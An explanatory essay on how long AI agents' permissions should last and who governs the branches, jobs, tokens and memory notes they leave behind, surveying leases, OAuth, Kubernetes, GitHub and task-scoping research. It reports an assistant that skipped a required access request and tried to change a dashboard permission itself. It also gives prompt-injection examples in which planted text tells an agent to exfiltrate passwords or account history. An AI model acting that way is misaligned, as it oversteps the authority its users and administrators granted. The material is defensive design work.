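# When an AI agent's permissions should end, and who governs what it leaves behind

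## Permissions, sessions and what an agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the steps toward a goal and other software carries them out. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also open and edit a company's files, run programs and send email. It needs permission for each of these actions from the system that holds the files or the account, and it usually leaves behind things it created. People who run agents therefore have to decide when the permission ends and who looks after what remains.

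The model produces only text. It acts on the outside world through tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "send this message" that a developer gives it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a repeating cycle. A host program shows the model descriptions of the tools, and the model writes a structured request that names one tool and its inputs. The host program runs the request and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next step. A study they cite counted 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Before a request runs, a component other than the model has to allow or refuse it, based on the permissions the agent holds.

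Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday morning to move a software project to a new version of a library, a package of ready-made code the project depends on. The task is the whole update. Reading the release notes and repairing the code that breaks are subtasks. A session is one continuous run of the agent. This task takes two sessions because the user wants to try the changes in between.

Along the way the agent makes five things. It opens a branch, a separate line of the project's code where it can make changes without affecting the main version. It writes a test file that checks the new library and schedules a job to run the tests every night at two o'clock. It creates a token, a digital pass that lets the job into the project. It also saves a memory note for its own later sessions. Each is an artefact, something an agent creates or changes that remains after the step that made it.

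### How the agent gets access

The crudest way to give an agent access is through the user's own login. The agent works with the user's password, or in a browser where the user has already signed in, and the service cannot distinguish its requests from the user's. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for giving programs limited access, lists the problems with sharing a password with another program. The program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit how long that access lasts. The user can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which revokes access for all the others as well.

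An administrator can instead give the agent its own account. The service's logs then show which actions came from the agent, and the administrator can close the account without affecting the user's. The agent still has to prove that the account belongs to it, and many programs do this with an API key, a long secret string that they send with every request. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of the key is enough, so a thief with a copy gets the same access as the agent. The key also carries no record of the task or of the person who asked for it. Administrators tend to withdraw such keys by hand and at irregular intervals.

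A token can be much narrower. It is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that its holder has a grant, meaning a permission for stated operations on stated resources under stated conditions. Hardt gives the example of a woman who wants a printing company to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in to a server that the site trusts and approves the request. The server issues the printing company a token for those photographs, and the company never sees her password. In the library update, a token could let the agent change branches in one project and do nothing else. It would still fit the task imperfectly, because ordinary OAuth tokens permit kinds of operation, such as reading files, and do not specify a task or expire when the task is complete.

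The last route is a stored approval. The agent asks before it installs a package, the user picks "always allow", and the agent's software stores the answer and applies it to later requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the original grant. Storing the approval applies one confirmation to operations that nobody had proposed when the user gave it. Permissions can also widen gradually. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes how a preference for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, can turn into permission to skip confirming a purchase.

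### Limits on what and how long

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. So a helper agent that only has to summarise the release notes should not have permission to change the code. They also defined a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. A capability for the library-update branch would give its holder access to that branch and no other.

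Least privilege also limits how long a permission lasts, usually through an expiry time after which the service refuses the token. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, gives each automated job a token that expires when the job finishes or when it reaches a time limit, whichever comes first. On GitHub's own machines the limit is six hours, which is also the longest a job may run. A job on a customer's machine may run for up to five days, but GitHub can refresh its token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub's documentation recommends a personal access token, which is tied to a person rather than to the job, or some other method.

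A short expiry time can also be misleading, because many services issue a refresh token alongside the access token. A program can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens as the old ones run out, so an agent whose access token lasts one hour may keep its access for months. OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire, according to Watson (2026) in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft that the standard's working group is still revising.

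The draft would have services report two separate time limits, one for the user's permission and one for the refresh token. In its worked example, a user grants access for ten days, and the service requires the program to exchange its refresh token at least every seven. If the program makes an exchange on day 2, the new token lasts seven days, and the user's permission has eight days left. If it makes the exchange on day 7, the new token lasts only three days, because the draft forbids a refresh token from outlasting the permission behind it. If the program waits eight days to exchange its first token, the token has already expired, although the user's permission has two days left. Both limits depend only on elapsed time, so neither changes if the program finishes its work on day 1.

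A lease expires unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time, and uses leases to keep copies of files consistent across a network. In the paper's example, a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a program file. During those ten seconds it can reuse its own copy without asking the file server, but afterward it must check again. Anyone who wants to install a new version must wait until every leaseholder agrees or the leases run out. If a workstation crashes or loses its network connection, the wait is at most ten seconds.

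Shorter leases need more frequent renewal, but this adds less traffic than one might expect. For a file that only one machine used, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what the server would handle with no lease. That estimate was for file servers of the 1980s and is not a guide to how long an agent's lease should last. The way leases handle failure does apply to agents, because an agent whose session has crashed won't give back its permissions, and a lease expires anyway.

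### How valid permissions cause harm

A program can stay within its permissions and still do something its user had no right to do. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy, its author, calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for some optional output. The compiler's permission covered that file, so the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

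The compiler was a confused deputy because it held permissions from both its owner and its user and could not specify which one an action relied on. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which works like a ticket. The user would pass the compiler a ticket for the output file with the request, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to that file.

Agents face a version of this problem in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The new library's release notes might contain a line telling any AI agent to copy the project's passwords to an outside address. The attacker, who has no access to the project, relies on the agent's access. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, in which untrusted text causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. If the agent follows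 the instruction, the damage depends on what it has permission to do at that moment. This is one reason the duration of permissions matters even when the agent's owner trusts it.

A permission can also become invalid after a system checks it but before the system acts on it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report, gets approval and queues the message for delivery. If the recipient's contact details change or the reviewer withdraws the approval while the message is waiting, the earlier check no longer justifies sending it, but a system that checks only when the message enters the queue will send it anyway.

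### What the library update leaves behind

In the library update, suppose the first session runs on Monday from nine to eleven and the second on Wednesday from three to five in the afternoon, when the user accepts the change. The user wants the nightly tests to continue for two weeks in case the new library causes trouble. The figures in the table are illustrative, not measurements of a real agent.

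| Item | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Each session | 2 hours | The agent stops running |
| The task | 56 hours | The user accepts the change |
| The agent's own token | 5 days | Expiry |
| Branch | No limit | Someone deletes it |
| Test file | No limit | Someone deletes it |
| Nightly job | No limit, though the user needs it for 14 days | Someone switches it off |
| The job's token | 90 days | Expiry |
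| Memory note | No limit | Someone erases it |

Security researchers use the term "lingering authority" for a temporary permission that remains usable after the reason for giving it has ended. The agent's own token is an example. It is valid for 120 hours, but the agent works for only four of them, and 64 remain after the task is over. During those 64 hours, a thief with a copy of the token could change the project's code. The agent itself could also do so if someone started it on an unrelated task and it read a planted instruction. The job's token is a worse case because it stays valid for 76 days after the user stops needing the tests.

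An artefact can also outlast the access used to create it. The agent's token expires on Saturday morning, which protects the project but also means the agent can no longer delete the branch or switch off the job. The job has its own token, so it keeps running unless the service has linked the two tokens. Somebody else now needs to know that the job exists and have the right to remove it.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the other unsolved. The project's owner could replace the 90-day token with the kind that GitHub issues, which expires at the end of each run. There would then be no long-lived secret to steal. But GitHub would issue a new token at two o'clock every morning for as long as the schedule remained, so the access would continue however soon each token expired.

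How much a leftover artefact matters depends on what it can do. A forgotten branch takes up a little storage and may confuse a colleague, but it starts nothing. The nightly job, however, starts itself, uses its token and runs code with no agent session open and nobody watching. The token starts nothing by itself, but it lets whoever holds it act, so it is a concern along with the job.

A passive artefact can become dangerous because of what surrounds it. The test file is plain text, but the nightly job runs it with the job's permissions. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore choose what the job does with those permissions, including people nobody would have given the token.

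The effect of a memory note similarly depends on its reader. Ding and colleagues use "actionability" for the difference between a stored item that serves as evidence and one that serves as a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to carry out. A note saying that the new library writes dates in a different format is evidence. A note saying that the user lets the agent install packages without asking will work as a permission if the next session accepts it without checking. Even if that note was accurate when the agent wrote it, it has no expiry date.

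The mixture also makes removal harder than deleting a list of items. If someone revokes the job's token but overlooks the job itself, the tests still run every night and fail because they lack access. A colleague who sees the failures and doesn't know the history may well fix them by issuing a new token.

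## Arguments about when a permission should end

In the library update, the agent's token stayed valid for 64 hours after the user accepted the change, because someone had chosen its expiry date before the work began. A different rule would have ended the access sooner or later than that. Seven rules are plausible, and each depends on a different event that a person or a program has to notice. The last column of the table applies each rule to the agent's permission to change the project's code.

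| Rule | The grant ends when | In the library update |
|---|---|---|
| One use | The service has accepted one named operation, or the unused grant expires | After each change |
| Subtask end | A trusted event shows that one part of the job is over | When the repairs are complete |
| Task end | A trusted event shows that the whole job is over | Wednesday at 5 p.m. |
| Session end | The agent's continuous run stops | Monday at 11 a.m., and again on Wednesday at 5 p.m. |
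| Fixed time | A set period has passed | Saturday at 9 a.m., with a five-day token |
| Explicit release | The agent or its user gives the access up | Whenever someone remembers |
| Life of the artefact | The thing the agent made ceases to exist | When someone deletes the branch |

A system can apply several of these conditions at once and end the grant when the first one is met. GitHub's job tokens, for example, expire when the job ends or when they reach a time limit, whichever comes first.

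### Rules that follow the work

The narrowest rule gives the agent permission for one operation. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, argues for this rule using an incident from testing. A tester told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the access request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permission itself. In Vuppala's design, the user confirms a single request for viewing access to one dashboard. The request system accepts a matching submission once, and the authority expires if unused. If the reply is lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Without this provision, a network fault could leave the agent unable to find out whether its request had arrived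 after it had used up its permission.

In the library update, one-use grants would suit installing the package and merging the branch into the main version. They would suit the repairs badly, because the repairs take dozens of small edits and a user who had to confirm each one would probably stop reading them.

A permission that ends with the subtask covers several related operations. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that permissions shrink each time one agent hands work to another. The receiving agent should get only the resources its part of the job requires, so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach everything else. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, takes the same position in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*.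 He would also check whether an agent's permissions disappear when its work is finished.

In the library update, the agent could have read-only access while it reads the release notes and receive write access only when it starts the repairs. If the notes contained a planted instruction, the agent couldn't act on it yet. The protection is partial, because the notes may still be in the model's context when the agent gets write access. If the agent decides when the subtask is over, a misled agent can delay that decision and keep its write access. A separate program could decide instead, but it may revoke access while the agent still needs it, and researchers have begun to measure how much this hinders the agent's work.

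In *The Agent Access Model*, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock ties the credential to the whole task. Companies designed service accounts, the logins that programs use, for long-lived software such as payroll systems. When a short-lived agent gets the same sort of credential, copies remain after the work ends, and a thief can find them in memory and logs. In Silverlock's design, someone approves a template for each type of task in advance. At the start of a run, the system compares the template with the person's permissions and the agent service's permissions, and grants only what all three allow. The agent cannot expand these permissions during the run. The paper does not measure how well the design works.

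Silverlock has short tasks in mind. His main example has a ten-minute limit, and he counts the same agent's scheduled run the next night as a new task. The library update lasts 56 hours, and the agent works for four of them. A single permission covering the whole update would eliminate the 64 hours of access after acceptance, but the agent would still have access for 52 idle hours in the middle, while the user tries the changes.

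Somebody also has to decide when a task is complete. Tomašev and colleagues leave this to whoever delegated the work, and the task closes once that party verifies the result. The user's acceptance on Wednesday is an example. If the user never accepts the result, the task stays open. An agent that watches an inbox indefinitely has no final result to verify.

The end of a session is much easier to detect, because the host program knows when it has stopped running the agent. GitHub revokes its coding agent's token when the session is complete (Zhade, 2025, *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*). Under this rule, the agent in the library update would have access for four hours instead of 120 and would receive a new token on Wednesday. The rule protects less when one session covers several tasks. If the user asks the same running agent to answer an email, the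 agent can still change the project's code while it reads text written by a stranger.

### Time limits and explicit release

A fixed time limit ends a permission even if nobody notices that the work has stopped, just as a lease still expires if the machine holding it crashes. But someone has to guess the duration, and in the library update both obvious guesses are poor. A one-day token would have expired before the second session, and the five-day token lasted until Saturday.

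Explicit release avoids the guess by leaving access in place until someone gives it up. Anthropic offers this for sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, that run on its servers. A setup command reads the GitHub token already on the user's computer, asks for confirmation and stores an encrypted copy. Later sessions use that copy until the user removes it, and Anthropic's instructions say a session the user starts can reach any repository the token can. Claude Code can also watch a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch) and push fixes when tests fail or a reviewer comments. Anthropic says users can end this by switching the feature off or telling Claude to stop watching.

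The case for explicit release is that some work has no predictable end, and the user's judgment is a better guide than a time limit to whether it is still useful. The weakness is that people forget to end permissions, especially when nothing goes wrong. The user who wanted two weeks of nightly tests will hear about the job if the tests fail, but has little reason to think about it again if they pass every night.

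### How much idle access each rule leaves

Suppose an agent has a permission, such as the right to publish a package, throughout an 8-hour task but needs it for only 6 minutes. The permission is idle but usable for the other 474 minutes, or almost 99% of the time. During any of those minutes, a planted instruction could lead the agent to use it.

Whether a five-minute token helps depends on how it is renewed. If the host program renews the token automatically until the task ends, it issues 96 tokens in a row, and the agent can publish a package at any moment of the eight hours, so the 474 minutes remain.

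The short token helps against theft. A thief who copies one from a log at a random moment can use it for two and a half minutes on average, and never more than five minutes after its issue, compared with an average of four hours for a single eight-hour token. This advantage disappears if the thief can also renew the token, so Silverlock binds each token to a secret key that the host program keeps and the model never sees. A copied token doesn't work without the key.

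The idle time falls only if the system stops renewing the token when the agent doesn't need the permission. If the agent needs it for 6 minutes in one stretch, two 5-minute tokens are enough, and the permission is usable for 10 minutes, 4 of them idle. If the agent needs it for one minute at six widely separated times, it uses six tokens, and the permission is usable for 30 minutes, 24 of them idle. Something other than the agent has to judge the need, because a misled agent will also ask for the token.

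Renewal can also extend a permission past the end of the task. If a task has a maximum lifetime of 480 minutes, a five-minute token issued at minute 478 would work until minute 483. Silverlock prevents this by checking the original limits again at each renewal and not allowing renewals to extend the task's maximum lifetime, so that token would expire after two minutes.

### Endings that depend on risk

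The harm an unneeded permission can do depends on what it allows, not just how long it lasts. An agent that can read public release notes for 474 unnecessary minutes is less worrying than one that can move money for a single unnecessary minute. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore use different rules for different stakes. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could hold a standing permission, based on facts such as its membership of an organisation or a good reputation score. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, it would get access only when needed and only for the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

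The split is sensible, but reputation is a doubtful basis for standing access. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could raise its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A good record also gives limited protection against prompt injection, which can mislead even a reliable agent.

Some events should end a grant whichever rule is in force. Surapani and colleagues list eight triggers for revocation:

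- completion of the task
- cancellation of the workflow
- removal of a tool
- a change to the agent's prompt or model
- memory poisoning, in which someone plants harmful notes in the agent's memory
- a leaked credential
- abnormal patterns of requests
- a detected prompt injection

Only the first two concern the end of the work. If a tool is removed or the model changes, the agent is no longer the one somebody approved. The remaining four are signs of an attack or a fault, and they help only if someone detects them, so a successful but unnoticed injection triggers nothing. Surapani and colleagues also want a fresh approval when an agent gains tools, for example when one that could read a calendar can now send email.

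One proposal is to record every agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. An administrator could then suspend an agent after some odd requests and restore it if the requests had an innocent explanation. A retired agent's records would remain, so revoking its access wouldn't destroy the evidence of how the agent used it.

Silverlock argues that whether a permission ends should also depend on what the agent has read. In his example, an agent checks a payment processor's report against a company's ledgers each night. At first, the agent may contact the processor's support desk. When it requests the report, the host program withholds the report from the model until every enforcement point confirms that it has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to support, but the system refuses because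 the permission ended when the protected data arrived. The agent can regain the permission only in a newly authorised task. Silverlock concedes that a broad version of this rule would also block harmless work.

### Access that lasts as long as the artefact

Under the artefact rule, an agent may read, change and delete only the things it created, for as long as each exists. If its permissions expire early, an agent cannot clean up after itself. A permission limited to the branch and job an agent created would let the agent repair or remove them without access to the rest of the project, and nobody would have to judge when the task was over.

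The rule combines precedents from file storage, operating systems, server management and code hosting, none of which is a general rule for agents.

Google Drive comes closest. An app with the full Drive permission can see, edit, create and delete all of the user's files. A narrower permission called drive.file covers, in Google's wording, "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". When an app with this permission creates a file, Drive marks the file as accessible to that app. If the app later requests a file without such a mark, Drive reports the file as not found, even if the app supplies the correct identifier. The instructions for ReDriveApp, open-source code catalogued by Ecosyste.ms, warn that a script that switches from the full permission to drive.file loses access to any files it had opened but not created, until its users select them again. Google's *Requesting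 Minimum Scopes* includes guidance for developers whom the company's reviewers have asked to make this switch.

According to Google's instructions for desktop and mobile apps, an app whose token has expired can obtain a new one and again read and modify the files the user gave it access to earlier. The artefact rule would work this way in practice, with short-lived tokens and a lasting record of which items they cover.

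Drive departs from the rule in two ways. First, drive.file also covers existing files that the user opens with the app or picks for it, according to Google's definition as quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Google Drive builtin app verification*. Second, the mark belongs to the whole app, so an agent that had run under one app registration for a year could reach everything it had made for that user, for any task.

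File ownership is an older arrangement. On Linux and similar systems, each file records the number of the account that owns it, normally the account whose program created it. The owner can change who else may read or write the file, and keeps this right after logging out or restarting the machine. Deleting a file depends mainly on permission to change the folder that holds it, so an agent can own a file and be unable to delete it.

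Ownership separates the agent's files from the user's only if the agent has its own account, because everything created under the user's login belongs to the user. Many coding agents are limited by folder instead. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions to let the agent write in the current working folder and block changes outside it. In the library update, that would protect the user's other projects, but the agent could still rewrite every file in this one, including those that people wrote.

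Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can delete artefacts along with whatever produced them. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains that an object can include a record of its owner's name and unique identifier. Kubernetes usually adds this record itself, for instance when a scheduled job creates individual runs. If someone deletes the owner, the system by default removes it at once and deletes its dependents in the background. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* also describes a foreground method, in which the system marks the owner for deletion but keeps it visible until the dependents it knows about have been deleted. The user can also choose to keep the dependents, which are then called orphans.

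Another mechanism, the finalizer, delays deletion until some condition is met. If someone deletes a storage volume that a running program still uses, the volume stays in a "Terminating" state until the program stops using it. Kubernetes also allows only users with permission to delete an owner to make a dependent block that owner's deletion.

These records control how long an object exists and give nobody access to it. They would still have helped with the library update. If the task had its own record, and the branch, the nightly job and the job's token all named it as their owner, deleting that record in the foreground would remove all three. The record would also stay visible until the clean-up was complete, so an unfinished clean-up would be easy to spot. But the three items may sit with different services. Kubernetes can delete only objects it controls, and a code host, an outside scheduler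 and an agent's memory have no common controller.

The fourth precedent already applies to agents. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push changes to a single branch, normally a new one whose name begins with "copilot/". Earlier GitHub documentation allowed it to push to any branch with that prefix, which would have included branches left over from other tasks. A person has to review and merge the result, and the user who asked for the work cannot approve it. The link with authorship has one exception, which is that the agent can write to an existing pull request's branch if someone calls it into that request, even if a person created the branch. GitHub revokes the agent's token at the end of the session, although the branch remains. GitHub thus adopts the artefact rule's narrow scope but not its duration.

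Another code-hosting service, code.storage, gives each token its own list of rules about which branches the holder may write to (*Branch Protection*), so two programs can work on the same project with different limits.

### Where the artefact rule fails

The most obvious problem with ending a permission when the artefact is deleted is that people rarely delete things, so the permission may never end. If the agent creates a branch for one library update a week and nobody removes the branches, after a year it can change 52 of them. An expiry date on each artefact would fix this, but then most permissions would end because of the date rather than a deletion.

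The plain rule depends on who created an item, which causes problems when both the agent and other people edit it. If a colleague adds a week of work to a branch the agent created, the agent may still delete the branch, including the colleague's work. A safer version would limit the agent to reading the item and proposing changes as soon as anyone else edits it. The plain rule can also stop the agent from correcting its own mistakes. If it changed one line incorrectly in a settings file that a person wrote, it can't go back to fix that line because it didn't create the file.

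Copies can turn a short permission into a permanent one. An agent with an hour's access to customer records could write a summary of them and, as the summary's creator, read it for as long as the file existed. Silverlock discusses a related leak between people, in which an assistant prepares an answer from data that only Alice may see and later reuses it for Bob. One direction he suggests is to label every retrieved item and stored answer with the authority under which the agent obtained it. With such labels, access to a summary could end when the permission for the original data ran out. Silverlock doesn't claim that anyone has built this end to end, and he doesn't trust the model to preserve the labels while it writes.

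The phrase "and nothing else" doesn't hold for the nightly job. The agent may edit the job because it made it, and editing the job gives the agent access, through the job's token, to everything the job can reach. The agent should therefore have fewer rights over a job than over a text file. It could pause or delete the job, but a person would approve any change to the job's instructions or token. Similarly, GitHub by default doesn't run automated workflows on the Copilot agent's code changes until someone with write access approves them.

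Finally, the agent can be wrong about what it made. Its memory may contain a branch name that a colleague has since reused for something else. The decision has to rest on a record the service made when the item was created, and that record has to identify the item by more than its name. Kubernetes' unique identifiers do this. Linux account numbers do it less well, because if an administrator deletes an account and later reuses its number, the new account gets all the old one's files.

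These cases don't count against a narrower rule. An agent could keep the right to inspect and switch off what a trusted record shows it made, until a fixed date and only while nobody else has worked on the item. It would need a new grant to edit anything.

### What happens to the artefact afterwards

Once the agent's access ends, the owner of the system can delete the artefact, transfer it, keep it as read-only or put it in quarantine. (Retiring an entire agent involves more formal offboarding.)

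Deletion suits things that grant authority but have no lasting value, such as the job's token. It is a poor choice for anything that may serve as evidence or that other work depends on. A finalizer can delay deletion while something is in use, but that doesn't protect an unused file that an investigator may want next month.

A transfer keeps useful work going, as long as the new owner is a named person who knows about it. GitHub attributes a scheduled agent's work to the user who set up the schedule, so there is always someone to ask. But if a planted instruction has altered a job, and the job then runs with its new owner's wider permissions, the transfer makes the attack worse. The new owner therefore needs to read the job before accepting it.

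Keeping an item read-only preserves evidence and stops tampering, but the item can still do harm. The nightly job would still run a read-only test file, and the next session could still rely on a read-only memory note.

Quarantine deals with that by keeping the item where nothing can run it or rely on it until someone has checked it. GitHub applies a similar check when changes are first created. InfoQ (2026) reports that agents in GitHub's agentic workflows can only propose changes, which the system holds in a buffer and analyses before committing. The drawback of quarantine is that checking takes attention. Silverlock recalls that Windows once asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading the prompts, and a long quarantine queue can lead reviewers to do the same.

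The library update would need all four. On Wednesday evening the user could delete the 90-day token and let GitHub issue a new one for each run. The project's maintainers would take over the test file with the rest of the code, and the user would become the named owner of the nightly job, with an end date two weeks away. The note about date formats could be kept as read-only. A note that the agent may install packages without asking should be quarantined until the user confirms it.

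## Experiments that set permissions for each task

A permission that an agent never receives doesn't have to be withdrawn later. Several research groups have therefore built systems that work out which permissions a task needs before the agent starts, and withhold the rest. Such a system can over-grant, giving the agent a permission that the task doesn't need and that an attacker may be able to use. It can also under-grant, withholding a permission the task does need, so that the task fails or a person has to step in.

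Letting agents choose their own tools has worked badly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

### A role limit, a classifier and banned combinations

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that chooses an agent's permissions based on the text of its task. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher evaluating his own design. The system grants a permission only if that permission passes three layers.

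1. **Role ceiling.** Each department has a fixed list of the permissions its agents may ever hold.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model gives each of 15 permissions a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the task is to need it. In the recommended setting, the riskiest permissions need a score of 0.8, the middle group 0.6 and the least risky 0.4.
3. **Banned combinations.** Some pairs are dangerous together. An agent that can read a customer database and also make web requests could send the data to an outside site, so the system removes one of the two.

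The system does all this before the agent opens a file or an email, so instructions planted there can't influence the result. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that also sets a limit for the whole task before any of the project's text is available. Neither arrangement helps if an attacker can alter the task description itself. Noyan accepts that his classifier would grant too much access if the description were poisoned.

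*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan's 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a test set of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Noyan generated the tasks in one pass and, in another, labelled each with the minimum permissions it required, so that the tasks would not be tailored to the labels. A human review of 60 tasks produced an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was measured after disagreements were settled, so the initial agreement was probably lower.

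Noyan also revised the company's policy and the tasks together, which cut the number of tasks that exceeded their department's ceiling from 46 to 3 (5 in the later evaluation). The ceilings therefore fit the tasks better than they would in a company that had not adjusted its policy to match.

### One task from its text to its permissions

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a file of account numbers and asks which of those customers still depend on the old library. The agent needs only read access to the uploaded file and the database. The table shows what happens to four permissions at each layer. The department's limits and the bans come from Noyan, but the task and the scores are made up for illustration.

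| Permission | Within Engineering's ceiling | Classifier's score | Granted after two layers | Granted after the bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an uploaded file | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Read the database | Yes | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Make web requests | Yes | 0.84 | Yes | No |
| Send email outside the company | No | 0.10 | No | No |

Outside email fails at the first layer and would have failed at the second. Web requests are in the riskiest group and need a score of at least 0.8, so the classifier's mistaken score of 0.84 lets them through. The third layer then removes them, because an agent in Engineering may not both read the database and make web requests. The agent starts with exactly the two permissions it needs.

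The same ban would stop a legitimate task if the engineer also wanted the agent to compare the accounts with a list on the library's website, because that requires web access.

### How often the permissions were wrong

Noyan trained the classifier, a 355-million-parameter model called RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with a simple statistical method based on word counts and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received a list of the permissions and six worked examples.

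| Classifier | Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | Tasks missing at least one needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

RoBERTa's figures use slightly lower thresholds than the recommended ones, but its rate of missing permissions was 21% at both settings. Noyan concludes that a small classifier can match a frontier model at this task. But Haiku was the smallest model in Anthropic's 4.5 range, so the comparison doesn't show how a stronger model would do. A gap of a few points also means little with 100 test tasks.

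Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks had to lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Raising every threshold to 0.8 brought RoBERTa's precision to 0.94 but left 27% of tasks without a needed permission. The lowest share of tasks that Haiku left without one was 10%, at a precision of 0.70.

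Changing the thresholds mostly trades one kind of error for the other. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a separate study in which frontier models left out permissions the work required and also granted sensitive ones that went unused. Making such a model more cautious won't fix both problems.

A finer list of permissions may help more. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the over-granting, weighted by risk. It covers both harmless and confidential records, so he proposes splitting it by sensitivity. He also estimated that using a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide whether to allow outside email would have reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%.

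The paper's headline figure is that the full system removes 84.4% of the "attack surface". Noyan calculated this by giving each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15 permissions. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the points and the classifier alone removed 84.2%. Removing permissions the task needs also raises the score, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score slightly, but only because the ceiling removed something necessary in two tasks, which increased the share of tasks missing a needed permission to 23%.

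The 84.4% is still close to the best possible score without harming any task. After classification, the average task kept 4.89 points of permissions, of which 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 of the 31 points on average, so a perfect choice of permissions would have removed at most about 86%.

The bans added nothing to this result, because the classifier never granted a banned pair in the 100 test tasks. To simulate an attacker bypassing the classifier, Noyan then applied the bans alone to the departments' full ceilings. The bans removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk points in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from a banned pair, but lost it because their department also held the other.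 He suggests applying the bans while the agent works, so that using one permission blocks the other, but hasn't tested this.

### Policies from trusted information

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, had earlier proposed Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each request. The model receives the request and information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name, email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of emails. If Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send messages from Alice to addresses at her company with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids it to delete anything. An ordinary program then checks each action against the policy.

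This is more precise than a list of 15 permissions, because it limits who may receive a message as well as whether the agent may send one. Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 file and email tasks five times each with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Conseca reduced the average number of tasks completed from 14.0 without a policy to 12.0. The agent completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes.

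The security test was much smaller, using one planted email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security problems. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort email. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

Conseca has trouble when the trusted information doesn't reveal what the task involves. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, Conseca has to write the policy without reading that email. In later work, *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers prepare policies in advance for the kinds of requests they expect, and Progent lets the policy change as the agent learns more.

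### Rules that need approval to widen

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also have a language model write rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. It then finds that it must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack permission to that account.

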